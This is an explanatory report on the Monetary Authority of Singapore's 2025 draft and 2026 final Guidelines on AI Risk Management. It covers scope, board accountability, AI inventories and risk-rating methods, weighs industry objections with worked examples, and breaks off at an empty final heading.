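# The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2025 Proposed Guidelines on AI Risk Management

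## What MAS proposed in 2025 and what became of it

The Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management set out what the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, expects of banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI. MAS published a draft for comment on 13 November 2025 (the Draft Guidelines) and issued the final version on 7 October 2026 (the Final Guidelines). Both versions apply to every financial institution that MAS supervises and cover all kinds of AI, including generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and AI agents, which plan and act with some autonomy.

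MAS broadly asks a firm to make its board and senior management accountable for AI risk, find out where it uses AI, judge how much risk each use carries and apply safeguards to match. These uses vary widely. In its detailed response to the consultation, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), a trade body of about 150 firms, mentioned helpdesk bots, contract review and anomaly detection alongside AI that influences decisions about clients. The same guidelines have to suit all these uses, in small firms as well as global banks, and much of the argument over the draft was about whether they did.

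### MAS and the force of its guidelines

MAS runs Singapore's monetary and exchange rate policy and supervises financial firms. Its 2010 monograph, *Tenets of Effective Regulation*, gives its mission as promoting non-inflationary growth and a sound and progressive financial sector. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* lists banks, insurers, capital markets intermediaries and payment services providers among the firms that the proposed guidelines would cover.

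In the monograph, MAS distinguishes between regulation and supervision. Regulation means setting specific rules of behaviour, especially legally enforceable ones, which MAS makes through legislation, regulations, directions and notices. The monograph does not list guidelines among these enforceable instruments. Supervision means monitoring and assessing an individual firm's risk profile, financial strength, governance and controls.

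The online library AML-CFT distinguishes between the notices and the guidelines that MAS issues. A notice imposes binding requirements on a whole class of firms, and MAS can make it a criminal offence to break one. Guidelines state principles or best practice. A firm that departs from them commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but how well it observes them may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of the firm. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* gives the same account of MAS's existing guidelines on outsourcing, technology risk and business continuity.

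Guidelines have practical force because they are linked to MAS's risk assessment of a firm. MAS can set higher or lower requirements for a particular firm where its circumstances call for it, so a poor assessment can lead to stricter requirements even without a fine. Hogan Lovells thinks the new text makes MAS more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections.

### Where the proposal came from

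MAS had been advising the industry on AI for seven years before the draft. In 2018, according to the law firm Linklaters, it issued 14 principles for firms' use of AI, covering fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT).

Generative AI advanced sharply in late 2022, and in mid-2023 MAS launched Project MindForge to work with financial firms on the technology's risks and opportunities. The first phase ended in November 2023 with a risk framework for generative AI. The second phase extended the work from banks to insurers and capital markets firms.

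In 2024 MAS also examined how AI was being used across key banks, in a thematic review. The legal directory Chambers dates an MAS information paper on managing the risks of AI models to December of that year. MAS based the draft on the bank review and discussions with financial firms, according to its announcement, which Mondo Visione reposted as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025).

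MAS meant the Draft Guidelines to complement FEAT, which sets out principles such as fairness and transparency. A firm can endorse those principles without knowing how many AI tools its staff use. Under the draft, it would need to know this and have procedures for finding out.

### What the draft contained

In the draft, MAS used the term AI for a model, a system or a use case. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a summary of the consultation paper, defines each. A model is a method that turns assumptions and input data into outputs such as estimates, decisions or recommendations. A system combines one or more models with other machine-based components. A use case is the specific real-world context in which a firm applies the model or system. For example, a formula fitted to past loans that estimates how likely a borrower is to default is a model. The software that feeds it applicants' data and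 displays the score is a system, and deciding on credit card applications is a use case.

Calculators and other tools whose outputs rest solely on predefined logic or rules do not count as AI. Without this exclusion, a spreadsheet that computes mortgage payments might pass for a model, because it also turns input data into an estimate. MAS probably excluded such tools because people who read the rules can tell what the tool will do with any input, but they cannot be sure of this with a model that has learned its behaviour from data.

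ASIFMA asked MAS to stop using the three terms interchangeably and to adopt the definition of an AI system from the OECD, whose definitions many governments borrow. The distinction matters because, in ASIFMA's view, risk comes from the use of AI and not from the model. The default formula, for example, poses far more risk when it settles applications by itself than when an analyst consults it for a quarterly report. A firm that rates the model once and applies that rating to every use will get some of them wrong.

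Hogan Lovells says MAS proposed the guidelines because financial firms are using more AI, and more complex AI, and the associated risks have grown. The risks it lists are hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), security vulnerabilities and infringements of personal data. MAS also said that when firms use AI in financial risk management, uncertainty about its output can lead to poor assessments and so to losses. ASIFMA wanted that passage put in more general terms. It also complained that MAS dwelt on risks and mentioned benefits only briefly, which firms might take as a hint not to adopt AI.

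The expectations themselves came in four parts:

- **Oversight** concerns the duties of the board and senior management.
- **Risk management systems, policies and procedures** are the means by which a firm identifies its AI, keeps an inventory of it and rates the risk.
- **Life cycle controls** are safeguards in twelve areas, from data management and fairness through testing and monitoring to the retirement of AI that a firm no longer needs.
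- **Capability and capacity** covers the competence of staff and the adequacy of the technology they run AI on.

A firm's measures under all four should be proportionate to its size, its activities and the risk of its AI.

### The objection to AI-specific guidelines

Most of ASIFMA's comments assumed that MAS would issue the guidelines and asked for changes. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund managers overseeing US$54.3 trillion, questioned whether MAS should issue such guidelines at all. In the *Letter from the Investment Company Institute* (2026), dated 30 January, ICI's chief global affairs officer, Tracey Wingate, called the approach "detailed and relatively prescriptive" and gave three reasons against it.

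Wingate argued that existing rules are sufficient. Fund managers must give investors true, accurate and fair information, and must maintain their cybersecurity and operational resilience, whether or not they use AI. These rules already apply if a manager's chatbot misinforms an investor. Wingate also predicted that rules aimed at particular technologies would make managers less willing to build new services or adopt useful AI tools. Finally, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, was considering whether AI called for further tools or recommendations. ICI wanted MAS to review the results before going ahead, so that rules in different countries would be consistent. In the meantime, it preferred voluntary work with the industry, as in MindForge.

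The argument from existing rules is strong on outcomes but weaker on process. A duty to inform investors accurately defines what a manager is accountable for, but does little to help it notice when a supplier has changed the model behind a product. ASIFMA reported that its members worry about this because suppliers change their AI products often and without notice. ICI also represents only fund managers, while MAS was writing for banks and insurers too.

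The chilling effect is a plausible prediction, but Wingate cited no tool that a manager had shelved for fear of such guidelines. *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes the draft as generally less prescriptive than the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI, but detailed enough to require major compliance work from firms in Singapore. It also refers to controls that firms "must adopt", which overstates the guidelines' legal force, though many compliance departments may read them that way.

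ICI could cite MAS's own principles to argue for waiting for IOSCO. MAS wrote in 2010 that its regulation should be consistent with international standards. But it also wrote that its rules must keep pace with new risks, and that Singapore sometimes goes beyond the international standard. IOSCO had not yet decided whether to produce anything, so waiting for it had no clear end date.

MAS argues that guidelines would encourage AI use rather than chill it. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director, said in the November 2025 announcement that clear supervisory expectations would support firms in using AI, and that guidelines proportionate to risk would enable responsible innovation. The reasoning is that a firm unsure what its supervisor will accept may hold back more than one that has been told. This is plausible, but it depends on clear guidance, and ASIFMA's response lists many terms that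 its members could not interpret with confidence.

When it issued the final text, MAS added that other financial regulators and international bodies were also stressing the need to manage AI risks while letting firms benefit from AI. It reported "strong support" from respondents for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. ASIFMA backed such an approach in nearly the same words in its letter, but then asked for changes to many individual paragraphs. Even ICI asked for proportionality and flexibility if MAS insisted on going ahead. Respondents' support for the general approach therefore tells us less about what they thought of the draft's details.

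### From the draft to the final text

The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. On 20 March, while still reviewing the responses, MAS announced an AI Risk Management Toolkit, the product of MindForge's second phase. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners developed it, according to the MAS release published by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and AI agents.

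Its main part is an "operationalisation handbook" in four sections, matching the four parts of the draft. Hogan Lovells count 17 "Considerations" (recommendations on particular themes), each with a set of "Practices" (actions a firm can take to carry out the recommendation). A supplement collects case studies in which financial firms describe what they tried and what they learned. There is also a separate handbook for executives. MAS said that the operationalisation handbook would change to reflect the industry's maturing use of AI and MAS's own supervisory expectations, and that a new working group of MindForge members and other practitioners would develop further resources. ICI had hoped for this sort of collaboration in place of guidelines, but MAS treated it as a companion to them.

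MAS issued the Final Guidelines on 7 October 2026. That July, it had set up a taskforce with the Association of Banks in Singapore on the cyber and technology risks that the most advanced AI models pose. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations as clear accountability for AI risk, risk management across the AI life cycle, management of third-party AI risks, and application in proportion to risk. The draft already included all of these. MAS left open what further guidance to give on AI agents and plans to consult the industry on this in 2027.

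The timetable changed. MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months from the date of issue, as Linklaters noted. ASIFMA did not object to 12 months so long as MAS supplied self-assessment checklists, toolkits and templates. But it asked MAS to consider a longer or phased timetable, because the guidelines were so broad and many firms had to satisfy regulators in several countries at once. It suggested phasing in the requirements on inventories, life cycle management and third-party governance.

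MAS did phase the Final Guidelines. Tan gives the dates by section number, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a database of regulation, gives them by subject. Together they produce this schedule:

| Part of the Final Guidelines | Transition proposed in the draft | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 3 and 4: oversight and risk management systems | 12 months after issue | 7 October 2027 |
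| Sections 5 and 6: life cycle controls and capability | 12 months after issue | 7 October 2028 |

Each subject now appears one section later than it did in the draft, where board duties were in section 2 and technology infrastructure was in section 5.

ASIFMA thus got an extra year for life cycle controls, which in the draft included the controls on third-party AI. It did not get an extra year for inventories if they are still part of the risk management systems, as they were in the draft. Putting inventories first makes practical sense because, under the draft, the strength of many life cycle controls depends on how much risk a firm has found in a given use of AI, and a firm cannot rate a use it has not yet identified.

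## Deciding how far the Guidelines apply and who is accountable

A firm has to work out whether it needs an inventory of its AI before building one. In an annex to the draft, MAS explained how firms should apply the guidelines "in a proportionate manner".

Every firm would need at least a basic policy on AI use. A firm that uses AI as an integrated part of its business processes would also need oversight frameworks, a way to identify its AI, an inventory and risk ratings. Life cycle controls would depend on how relevant they are to a particular use and how much risk that use carries.

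Even a firm that has never bought an AI product needs the basic policy, because its staff can open a chatbot in a browser. Without the policy, they may not know whether they are allowed to paste a client's portfolio into the chatbot.

ASIFMA wanted MAS to present the Annex's expectations of firms in this position as illustrations, not prescriptions. It also noted that two parts of the Annex seemed inconsistent. Paragraph 3 suggests that basic policies are enough where AI is not integrated, but footnote 13 indicates that life cycle controls may still apply. MAS may have had in mind uses that are occasional but risky. But a firm would have to judge the risk of its uses to identify these, and MAS otherwise proposes risk ratings only where AI is integrated.

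### Which uses count as integrated

In paragraph 2(a) of the Annex, MAS linked integrated use to whether a firm is "materially dependent" on AI. In its examples, IT helpdesk bots and contract review tools meet this test, but using AI to summarise research papers does not.

ASIFMA's members did not understand why research summaries were excluded. It was probably because no business process stops without them. An analyst who loses the chatbot can read the paper instead. A helpdesk chatbot is different if the firm has cut its support staff and sends every request to the bot first. If so, the test mainly measures how much a firm relies on AI, and a firm can rely heavily on a tool whose mistakes do little harm.

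This brings low-risk tools into scope, which was ASIFMA's main objection to the Annex. Bad printer advice from a helpdesk bot doesn't harm clients, but using the bot could require a firm to have an inventory, a rating process and an oversight framework. ASIFMA had similar concerns about anomaly detection, basic automation and tools that extract or label data. It wanted AI that influences client decisions or regulated activities to be clearly in scope, with minimal obligations for internal tools. As a precedent, it cited MAS's existing rules on outsourcing and technology risk, which it said reserve the stricter obligations for material or critical cases.

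The objection is convincing for the helpdesk bot but less so for some other examples. A contract review tool that misses an unlimited liability clause can cost a firm a great deal, even if no client ever sees the tool. An anomaly detector might look for failing servers or for money laundering. ASIFMA itself wrote that whether a tool is internal should inform the risk assessment but not automatically determine it. To apply that principle, a firm has to examine its internal tools at least briefly, which makes some identification and rating hard to avoid.

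Part of ASIFMA's worry came from footnote 33, where MAS suggested that firms should regard a high-risk use as integrated. ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm that a low-risk use could also be integrated. The footnote, as ASIFMA describes it, already allows for this, since high risk is only one way for a use to qualify as integrated. ASIFMA's more important question about the footnote was whether AI used in a regulated activity is automatically high-risk, given that MAS had emphasised uses in critical business lines or regulated activities. If so, a fund manager would have to treat much of its AI as high-risk, because managing funds is a regulated activity.

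ASIFMA also asked what "materially dependent" means, but warned MAS against any definition or threshold that would stop firms from judging this in their own circumstances. It thought high-level principles might work best. A threshold that treats a firm as dependent once AI handles half the cases in a process would be easy to apply, but would miss a tool that handles only the most difficult 5%. A general principle could catch that tool, but two firms might apply it in good faith and reach different conclusions.

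### A small fund manager near the line

Staff at a fund manager with ten employees might use a chatbot to summarise research papers for their own reading. This matches the Annex's example of a use that is not integrated, so, footnote 13 aside, the firm needs little more than a basic policy. One of the staff might later start including the summaries in a monthly letter to clients.

The dependence test may give the same answer as before, because staff wrote the letter themselves last year and could do so again. Footnote 33 might lead to a different answer if the letter is part of a regulated activity, for example because it recommends investments. A summary that misreports a paper's findings could then affect what clients do with their money.

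ASIFMA proposed counting tools that can generate client-facing content as an integrated part of the business process. This would give a clearer result, because the fund manager would then need to record the use, rate it and make someone responsible for overseeing it.

Taken literally, though, this criterion is too broad. The chatbot could generate client-facing content from the day the firm began using it, even though only staff read its summaries at that point. Almost any chatbot could do the same, so the criterion would cover many of the low-risk internal uses that ASIFMA wanted to exclude. It also fits poorly with ASIFMA's view that risk comes from how a firm uses AI. A better criterion would be whether the content reaches clients.

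For one monthly letter, the extra work might be modest: an inventory entry, a rating and a person who checks each summary against the paper. The firm may find it harder to notice that it now needs more than the basic policy, because it has bought no new software and the compliance officer won't see a purchase request. The basic policy could help by requiring staff to ask before they send AI-generated material outside the firm.

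Tan reports that firms should assess how best to meet the expectations in the Final Guidelines based on the nature and scale of their AI use, and Xinhua says that they can tailor their approaches to their risk profiles. This discretion is close to the flexibility ASIFMA wanted. It supports a light approach for a small fund manager, but it does not settle whether the client letter makes the firm's use of AI integrated.

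### What the board and senior management must do

The MindForge handbook covers scope and oversight in one section, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*. The two are closely connected because someone has to approve the firm's view of how far the guidelines apply and answer for it if it is wrong.

In the draft, MAS made the board and senior management responsible for oversight. Their duties include setting the firm's risk appetite (the amount and kind of risk it will accept) and establishing frameworks to keep AI use within it. They should also foster a risk culture in which staff take AI risks seriously and report problems. They need to make clear who is accountable for what and know enough about AI to carry out these duties.

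A lender's board might decide, for instance, that AI may not reject a loan application unless a person has reviewed the case. Senior management would then set out who reviews the cases, how much time reviewers have and what happens when they disagree with the model. It could also report to the board on how often reviewers overrule the model. If they almost never do, the board might ask whether the reviews are more than a formality.

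ASIFMA thought the board's responsibilities in the draft might be too detailed. It wanted the board to set the overall tone, strategy and risk appetite frameworks, and to delegate implementation and day-to-day oversight to board committees and senior management. It said this better reflected how firms usually divide the work.

This division seems sensible because directors meet too rarely to supervise individual tools. But the board's part has to be specific enough to guide decisions. A credit department can do almost nothing with a statement that the firm has "a low appetite for AI risk", whereas it can act on the rule about rejected loans. To write such a rule, directors need some understanding of what the model does and how it can go wrong.

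ASIFMA largely agreed with MAS that boards and senior management should have training or appropriate AI knowledge, and compared this to provisions in MAS's technology risk guidelines. However, it tied what directors need to know to the narrower role it had proposed for them. A board that only sets strategy and risk appetite can know less about AI than one that also reviews how the firm carries them out.

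As Tan describes them, the Final Guidelines make the board and senior management responsible for effective oversight, with clear accountabilities. This includes setting a clear risk appetite, management frameworks, policies and procedures. Policies and procedures go beyond the tone and strategy that ASIFMA had in mind for boards, but the list covers the board and senior management together, so it would still allow a board to set the risk appetite and leave the procedures to management.

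### When a firm needs a committee

MAS also proposed that a firm with material overall exposure to AI risk set up a dedicated cross-functional committee to oversee that risk. Including people from different departments is useful because one tool can raise several kinds of problem. If AI drafts replies to customers, the security team may worry about attackers manipulating it, the privacy team about where customers' data goes, and the lawyers about what the replies promise.

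MAS asked respondents how firms should assess when their overall exposure becomes material, which is hard to determine. Firms cannot simply add up the ratings of individual uses. For example, a bank with one high-risk model that approves mortgages has greater exposure than a bank with 200 low-risk office tools if the highest rating decides, but possibly less if the number of uses counts.

It also matters whether the tools can fail together. Suppose each of the 200 tools has a 1% chance of failing in any month, so the bank should expect an average of two failures a month. If the tools fail independently, the bank will have a few isolated failures in most months. If they all rely on the same supplier's model and every failure comes from that model, it will have none in most months, but all 200 tools will fail at once about once every eight years. This could be much more serious, even though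 the average number of failures is the same.

ASIFMA asked MAS for examples or criteria that would show when AI risk warrants a committee, and suggested criticality to operations as one possible criterion. In answering MAS's question about committees, ASIFMA concentrated on whether firms should need a new committee and did not propose a way to measure overall exposure.

ASIFMA's members "firmly believe" that firms should not have to set up a separate AI committee. ASIFMA said most firms already have effective cross-functional bodies, such as risk and cybersecurity committees, or senior risk officers who can oversee AI. It understood MAS's aim as cross-functional oversight, and argued that firms could achieve this through existing structures. A separate committee would be more of a burden on smaller firms, where the same few people might sit on every committee.

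If ASIFMA is right about MAS's aim, the committee's name should matter less than its membership and remit. An existing risk committee could oversee AI if it includes the relevant departments and has time to discuss the subject. But a cybersecurity committee may have nobody who can judge whether a credit model treats applicants fairly, and a senior risk officer working alone does not provide cross-functional oversight. The case for a dedicated committee is stronger in a firm whose existing committees would have little time for AI.

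Xinhua's summary of the final text mentions clear accountabilities but not a committee. The omission is only weak evidence that MAS dropped the proposed committee, because the summary covers all the main expectations in a single sentence.

### Relying on a parent company's governance

Many firms in Singapore belong to international groups, and ASIFMA wanted them to be able to use existing committees elsewhere in their group. It said that many parent companies develop AI tools and the frameworks for governing them centrally. A second committee in Singapore would then repeat the global committee's work, possibly with less expertise and no power to change the tool.

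According to ASIFMA, MAS had contemplated letting firms rely on parent-level frameworks in paragraph 3.1 of the consultation paper. ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm this and to state that global boards, senior committees and regional forums could meet MAS's expectations. It also proposed broader wording, such as "governing bodies", so that a firm would not fall short merely because its group used a different structure. In return, a firm would have to apply the guidelines proportionately and demonstrate "appropriate local adaptation".

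That condition matters because a global committee may give little attention to a small market. Suppose a bank has 2% of its clients in Singapore and uses the same chatbot everywhere. If the chatbot misstates a Singapore rule, the error may barely affect the global figures while misleading many of the bank's Singapore clients. Someone needs to check the tool against local rules and be able to get it changed.

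ASIFMA asked for the same flexibility over individual roles. It wanted firms to be able to appoint a regional officer as the designated senior risk officer, instead of an employee based in Singapore, where this fits the group's governance. A regional officer may know the tools better and have more influence over the people who build them, but also has other countries to oversee and could be slower to learn of a problem in Singapore. Whether the officer can suspend a tool in Singapore without waiting for the parent company's approval probably matters most.

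ASIFMA recognised that shared structures could blur responsibility, and asked MAS to clarify how the board and senior management should divide their duties when a firm relies on such structures. The Final Guidelines address this concern in general terms by calling for clear accountabilities. Digital Policy Alert also mentions that the Final Guidelines apply to groups. ASIFMA wanted Singapore firms to be allowed to leave oversight to their parents, and a duty to manage AI risk across a group does not by itself allow that.

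## Finding, recording and rating a firm's uses of AI

Under the draft, a firm that uses AI as an integrated part of its business has to identify each use, record it in an inventory and rate its risk. Each step relies on the one before, so a mistake in an early step affects the later ones.

### Identifying AI

MAS proposed that firms establish definitions, criteria and processes for identifying AI consistently across all relevant business areas. The criteria have to put MAS's general definition into terms that staff without technical training can apply. An insurer's claims department might have a spreadsheet that subtracts the deductible, a tool that scores claims for fraud, and an email program with a button that summarises long messages. The definition covers the fraud tool and the button but not the spreadsheet. Staff may not recognise either as AI, because they think of the fraud tool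 as statistics and the button as part of their email. Asking whether people wrote all the rules that produce a tool's output would help staff classify it.

Firms should also assign clear roles for identifying AI, according to Baker McKenzie. No single department is likely to know about all of a firm's AI. Procurement staff, for example, know which products the firm has bought, but often not how people use them.

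One of these roles belongs to a designated control function, a department such as risk management or compliance that checks the business units' work. Kovrr's *MAS’s AI Risk Guidelines and Capital Resilience* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells risk quantification, says this function keeps classifications consistent and has the final word on them. Someone outside the business unit needs that power because a high rating means more testing and a later launch, which gives the unit a reason to rate its own tools low. Two departments may also classify the same product differently without that incentive.

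ASIFMA asked how the designated function would work with other control functions that already help to identify AI. For instance, a bank's data protection and technology risk teams may each keep a partial list. ASIFMA preferred to fit the work into the "three lines of defence" that firms use for other risks. In this model, business units manage their own risks, risk and compliance staff oversee them, and internal auditors check both.

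MAS also mentioned attestations, which are formal statements that something is true. For example, a department head might attest every year that the department has reported all its AI. ASIFMA was unsure whether the attestations were meant to cover the identification of AI, roles and responsibilities, or something else. It also asked whether firms should rely on attestations, automated discovery tools, or a mix of the two that depends on risk.

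A mix of scanning software and managers' attestations seems best, because each can find uses of AI that the other misses. Software that scans a firm's network may detect that 40 employees visit a chatbot's website, but not that one of them uses it to draft investment advice. That employee's manager may know about the drafts, but not that last month's update added AI to the department's accounting program. Managers can attest only to what they know, so a firm that relies on attestations alone may end up with an incomplete list even if every manager signs.

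### What the inventory contains

The draft called for an accurate, up-to-date inventory of AI use cases, systems or models. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* lists ten kinds of information the inventory should include. The table shows what a bank might enter for a hypothetical customer-service agent that can block payment cards.

| Attribute | Possible entry |
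|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer questions about cards; block cards when it suspects fraud |
| Scope | Retail customers in Singapore |
| Model type | Large language model connected to the card system |
| Data used | Customers' messages and card transactions |
| Dependencies | A supplier's model; the bank's card system |
| Life cycle status | In testing |
| Risk materiality rating | High before controls, medium after |
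| Validation status | Independent review under way |
| Roles | Head of card services is the owner |
| Documentation links | Test results; supplier's contract |

Clifford Chance's *Good practices for AI model risk management* (2025), which describes banks' practice before the draft, says that inventories help banks monitor aggregate risks and how models and systems depend on each other. If a supplier's model fails, a bank can search the dependencies column to find every tool that uses it. Most of the banks already had clear policies on what to include, who maintains the inventory and how to update it. The proposal would therefore change less for them than for a small firm with no inventory.

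MAS wanted firms to review the inventory regularly so that its attributes take account of newer AI technologies. Agents are one reason this is necessary. If a model only produces a score, a reviewer can learn much of what matters about it from the model type and data used. For an agent, the reviewer also needs to know what it can do without approval, and none of the ten attributes specifically covers permissions.

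### How gaps arise

A firm's AI inventory can become inaccurate within a month. Suppose a bank bought contract-storage software in 2022 that contained no AI. In 2026, an update adds an AI feature that flags unusual clauses, and the legal team starts relying on it. The bank has made no new purchase, so a check at purchase would not catch the change. If the supplier does not announce the feature, the staff who keep the inventory may learn of it only when a lawyer mentions it.

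MAS proposed that suppliers should notify firms of such changes, but ASIFMA asked when a supplier has "introduced" AI or is "incorporating" it, and whether this includes AI that runs in the background, such as a copilot (an assistant built into other software). ASIFMA wanted the requirements to focus on general-purpose AI providers that a firm contracts with directly. That would spare firms many trivial notices, but the contract software's supplier would probably not have to send one, so the bank would have to find the feature itself.

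The Final Guidelines make firms accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Firms therefore have good reason to look for such AI. A bank could reduce the risk of surprises by asking its main suppliers about new AI features every six months and having an administrator switch these features off until someone has assessed them.

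Gaps also arise when the technology stays the same but its use changes. A bank might use a model that predicts loan defaults for a quarterly report, then later use it to decide loan applications. The model would still have an entry, but its recorded purpose and rating would be out of date. Recording each use separately makes this easier to notice, because the new use would have no entry.

### How much to record

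ASIFMA objected that keeping full records for every use, model, system and third-party feature would be an "immense operational burden" and would discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed that firms record all the attributes for higher-risk uses and only a few for the rest, and said MAS's rules on technology risk and outsourcing already work this way.

Keeping shorter records for low-risk uses could greatly reduce the work. A bank that records ten attributes for each of 500 uses has 5,000 items to keep current. If only 50 uses are high-risk and the other 450 need four attributes each, the total falls to 2,300. However, the bank has to know something about a use before it can rate it low-risk, so the short record must contain enough to support the rating. It should probably also include dependencies, since many low-risk tools can fail together if they share a supplier.

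Some in the industry wanted shorter records, but FIX, a standards body for electronic trading, said AI inventories should be more granular than typical inventories of trading algorithms, according to Global Trading's *MAS’s AI proposals “overly broad”, industry says*. That extra detail is easier to justify for AI that places trades, where a small change can be expensive within minutes, than for a helpdesk bot. A firm could satisfy both sides by keeping detailed records of its trading AI and brief ones of its office tools.

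ASIFMA was also unsure whether uses that MAS did not regard as integrated, such as summarising research papers, could be left out of the inventory. A firm that uses AI only in this way may not need an inventory, but a bank with a credit model does. MAS's consultation question referred to an inventory of "all AI usage", which, taken literally, includes every analyst's use of a chatbot. One entry for the chatbot, listing the uses the bank permits, would be more practical than a separate entry for each analyst.

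Agents raise a similar problem. ASIFMA asked whether several agents running on one AI system need separate entries, which could make the inventory unmanageable. A bank might run three agents on the same system: one to answer questions about balances, one to block cards and one to write to customers about fraud. A single entry might not make clear that one of them can cut off a customer's access to money. But some systems create temporary agents for small tasks, and recording each one would be pointless. Grouping agents by what they do and which actions they can take would avoid both problems.

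Separate entries would still not show how errors pass from one agent to another. If the agent that answers questions wrongly flags a holiday purchase as fraud, the next may block the card and the third may send a letter confirming the fraud. ASIFMA asked for guidance on how risks grow along such chains. A bank could start by rating the whole chain as one use.

### Inventories kept outside Singapore

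Many international groups already maintain one inventory for all their countries, with input from each region. ASIFMA wanted MAS to accept these inventories if they meet the requirements. Copying the entries into a second inventory in Singapore would add work, and the two versions could become inconsistent. But a global inventory needs to allow different ratings for different countries. A chatbot that answers general questions in one country may recommend products to customers in another, and a single rating would be wrong for at least one of them.

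The group also has to know which entries concern Singapore. ASIFMA gave three possible cases: AI that supports clients whose business is booked in Singapore, AI used by staff based there, and AI in global platforms that have little to do with the country. It asked MAS for a clear definition so that the scope would not be too broad.

A firm would miss some uses of AI if it counted only those that affect clients in Singapore, or only those that involve staff there. A model in London might set the price of a loan to a Singapore client without any staff in Singapore using it. An analyst in Singapore might use AI to advise clients in Australia. Counting uses that meet either test would include both examples, but it would also include the spam filter that protects every employee's email worldwide. The firm could keep the record for the filter brief, so that including it takes little work.

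### Impact, complexity and reliance

MAS left firms to develop their own method of rating risk, as long as it covered at least impact, complexity and reliance. The banks that Clifford Chance describes already considered these three factors.

- **Impact** is how much harm the AI could do to the firm, its customers and others if it goes wrong.
- **Complexity** concerns how difficult the AI is to understand and predict, for example because its workings are opaque or it interacts with many other systems.
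- **Reliance** is how far the firm depends on the AI, including how much it lets the AI decide or do without a person's involvement.

Firms would rate each use of AI twice, for inherent risk materiality before applying controls and for residual risk materiality afterwards. Kovrr says the residual rating must be within the firm's risk appetite before the firm deploys the AI. The inherent rating remains useful after deployment because it shows how much the firm relies on its controls. If the firm later removes a control, the residual rating is no longer valid.

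### A worked example

MAS does not prescribe a formula for combining impact, complexity and reliance. The example below applies two possible formulas to invented scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for three uses of AI: a simple model that approves loans, a complex coding assistant for the firm's own programmers, and the customer-service agent that can block cards. The first formula adds the three scores. The second multiplies impact by reliance and leaves out complexity.

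| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Sum of all three | Impact × reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-approval model | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Coding assistant | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Card-blocking agent | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| Card-blocking agent with human approval | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 8 |

The two formulas rank the coding assistant differently. Addition ranks it above the loan model, because its four extra points for complexity outweigh the loan model's three extra points for impact. Multiplication ranks it far below the loan model, which ties with the card-blocking agent. If the firm can do only two independent reviews this month and ranks by addition, it would review the card-blocking agent and the coding assistant, and the loan model would have to wait.

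The last row shows the agent's residual rating after the firm requires a person to approve every card block, which reduces reliance from 5 to 2. The total falls from 14 to 11, or by about 21%, while the product falls from 20 to 8, or by 60%. The firm could now launch the agent if its limit for deployment were a product of 10, but not if the limit were a total of 10.

The reliance score of 2 may be too low. An employee who approves 300 blocks a day might accept nearly all of them without looking. Approval also can't catch fraud that the agent misses, because the employee never sees those cases. While a genuine case of fraud waits for approval, the thief can keep spending.

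It also isn't obvious whether human approval is part of the use or a control on it. A bank that designs the agent with human approval from the start might enter 2 as its inherent reliance score, while a bank that adds approval later would enter 5. The same agent would then have different inherent ratings at the two banks. The control function could prevent this by telling everyone to score inherent risk as if nobody checked the AI's output.

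### Should complexity count?

Most ASIFMA members thought complexity should not be a primary factor in a rating. They argued that it is not a reliable guide to real harm, since a simple model that affects clients can be riskier than a complex internal tool, and that the criterion would become outdated as AI develops. ASIFMA wanted impact and reliance to determine the rating, with a model's characteristics and novelty as secondary modifiers.

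The example supports ASIFMA's objection to simply adding the scores, because the coding assistant scored above the loan model only on account of its complexity. ASIFMA also objected to classifying all AI agents as complex, which it said would make the dimension less useful. An agent that books meeting rooms would get the same high complexity score as the one that blocks cards, although the worst it is likely to do is leave a team without a room. ASIFMA also claimed that regulators worldwide are giving complexity less weight, but this is harder to assess because ASIFMA named no examples.

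The main argument for keeping complexity in the rating is that opaque systems are harder to test and their failures harder to foresee. If the loan model has six inputs with ten possible values each, a computer can try all million combinations. The card-blocking agent, however, reads free text, and a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10<sup>60</sup> possible messages of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test, and the agent's response may also depend on earlier messages.

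This affects how far a firm can trust its other scores. To score impact, someone has to imagine what could go wrong, which is easier for the loan model than for the coding assistant. The coding assistant got a 2 for impact because only employees use it. But if it writes a security flaw into the bank's payment app and the reviewers miss it, the impact could be a 5. Its product would then be 20, the same as the loan model's, instead of 8.

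A firm can take account of this without letting complexity dominate. For instance, it could increase the product by 10% for each point of complexity above 1. The loan model would stay at 20, the coding assistant would rise to 11.2 and the agent, before human approval, would rise to 28. This ranks the agent above the loan model, which is reasonable because the agent's failures are harder to predict. However, a percentage increase cannot correct a badly wrong impact score, so it would be wise to also have someone outside the project challenge low impact scores for complex tools.

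ASIFMA's approach seems compatible with the draft, which required firms to consider complexity but, according to Baker McKenzie, did not say how much weight to give it. The disagreement matters more if supervisors expect complexity alone to raise a rating.

### Other objections to the ratings

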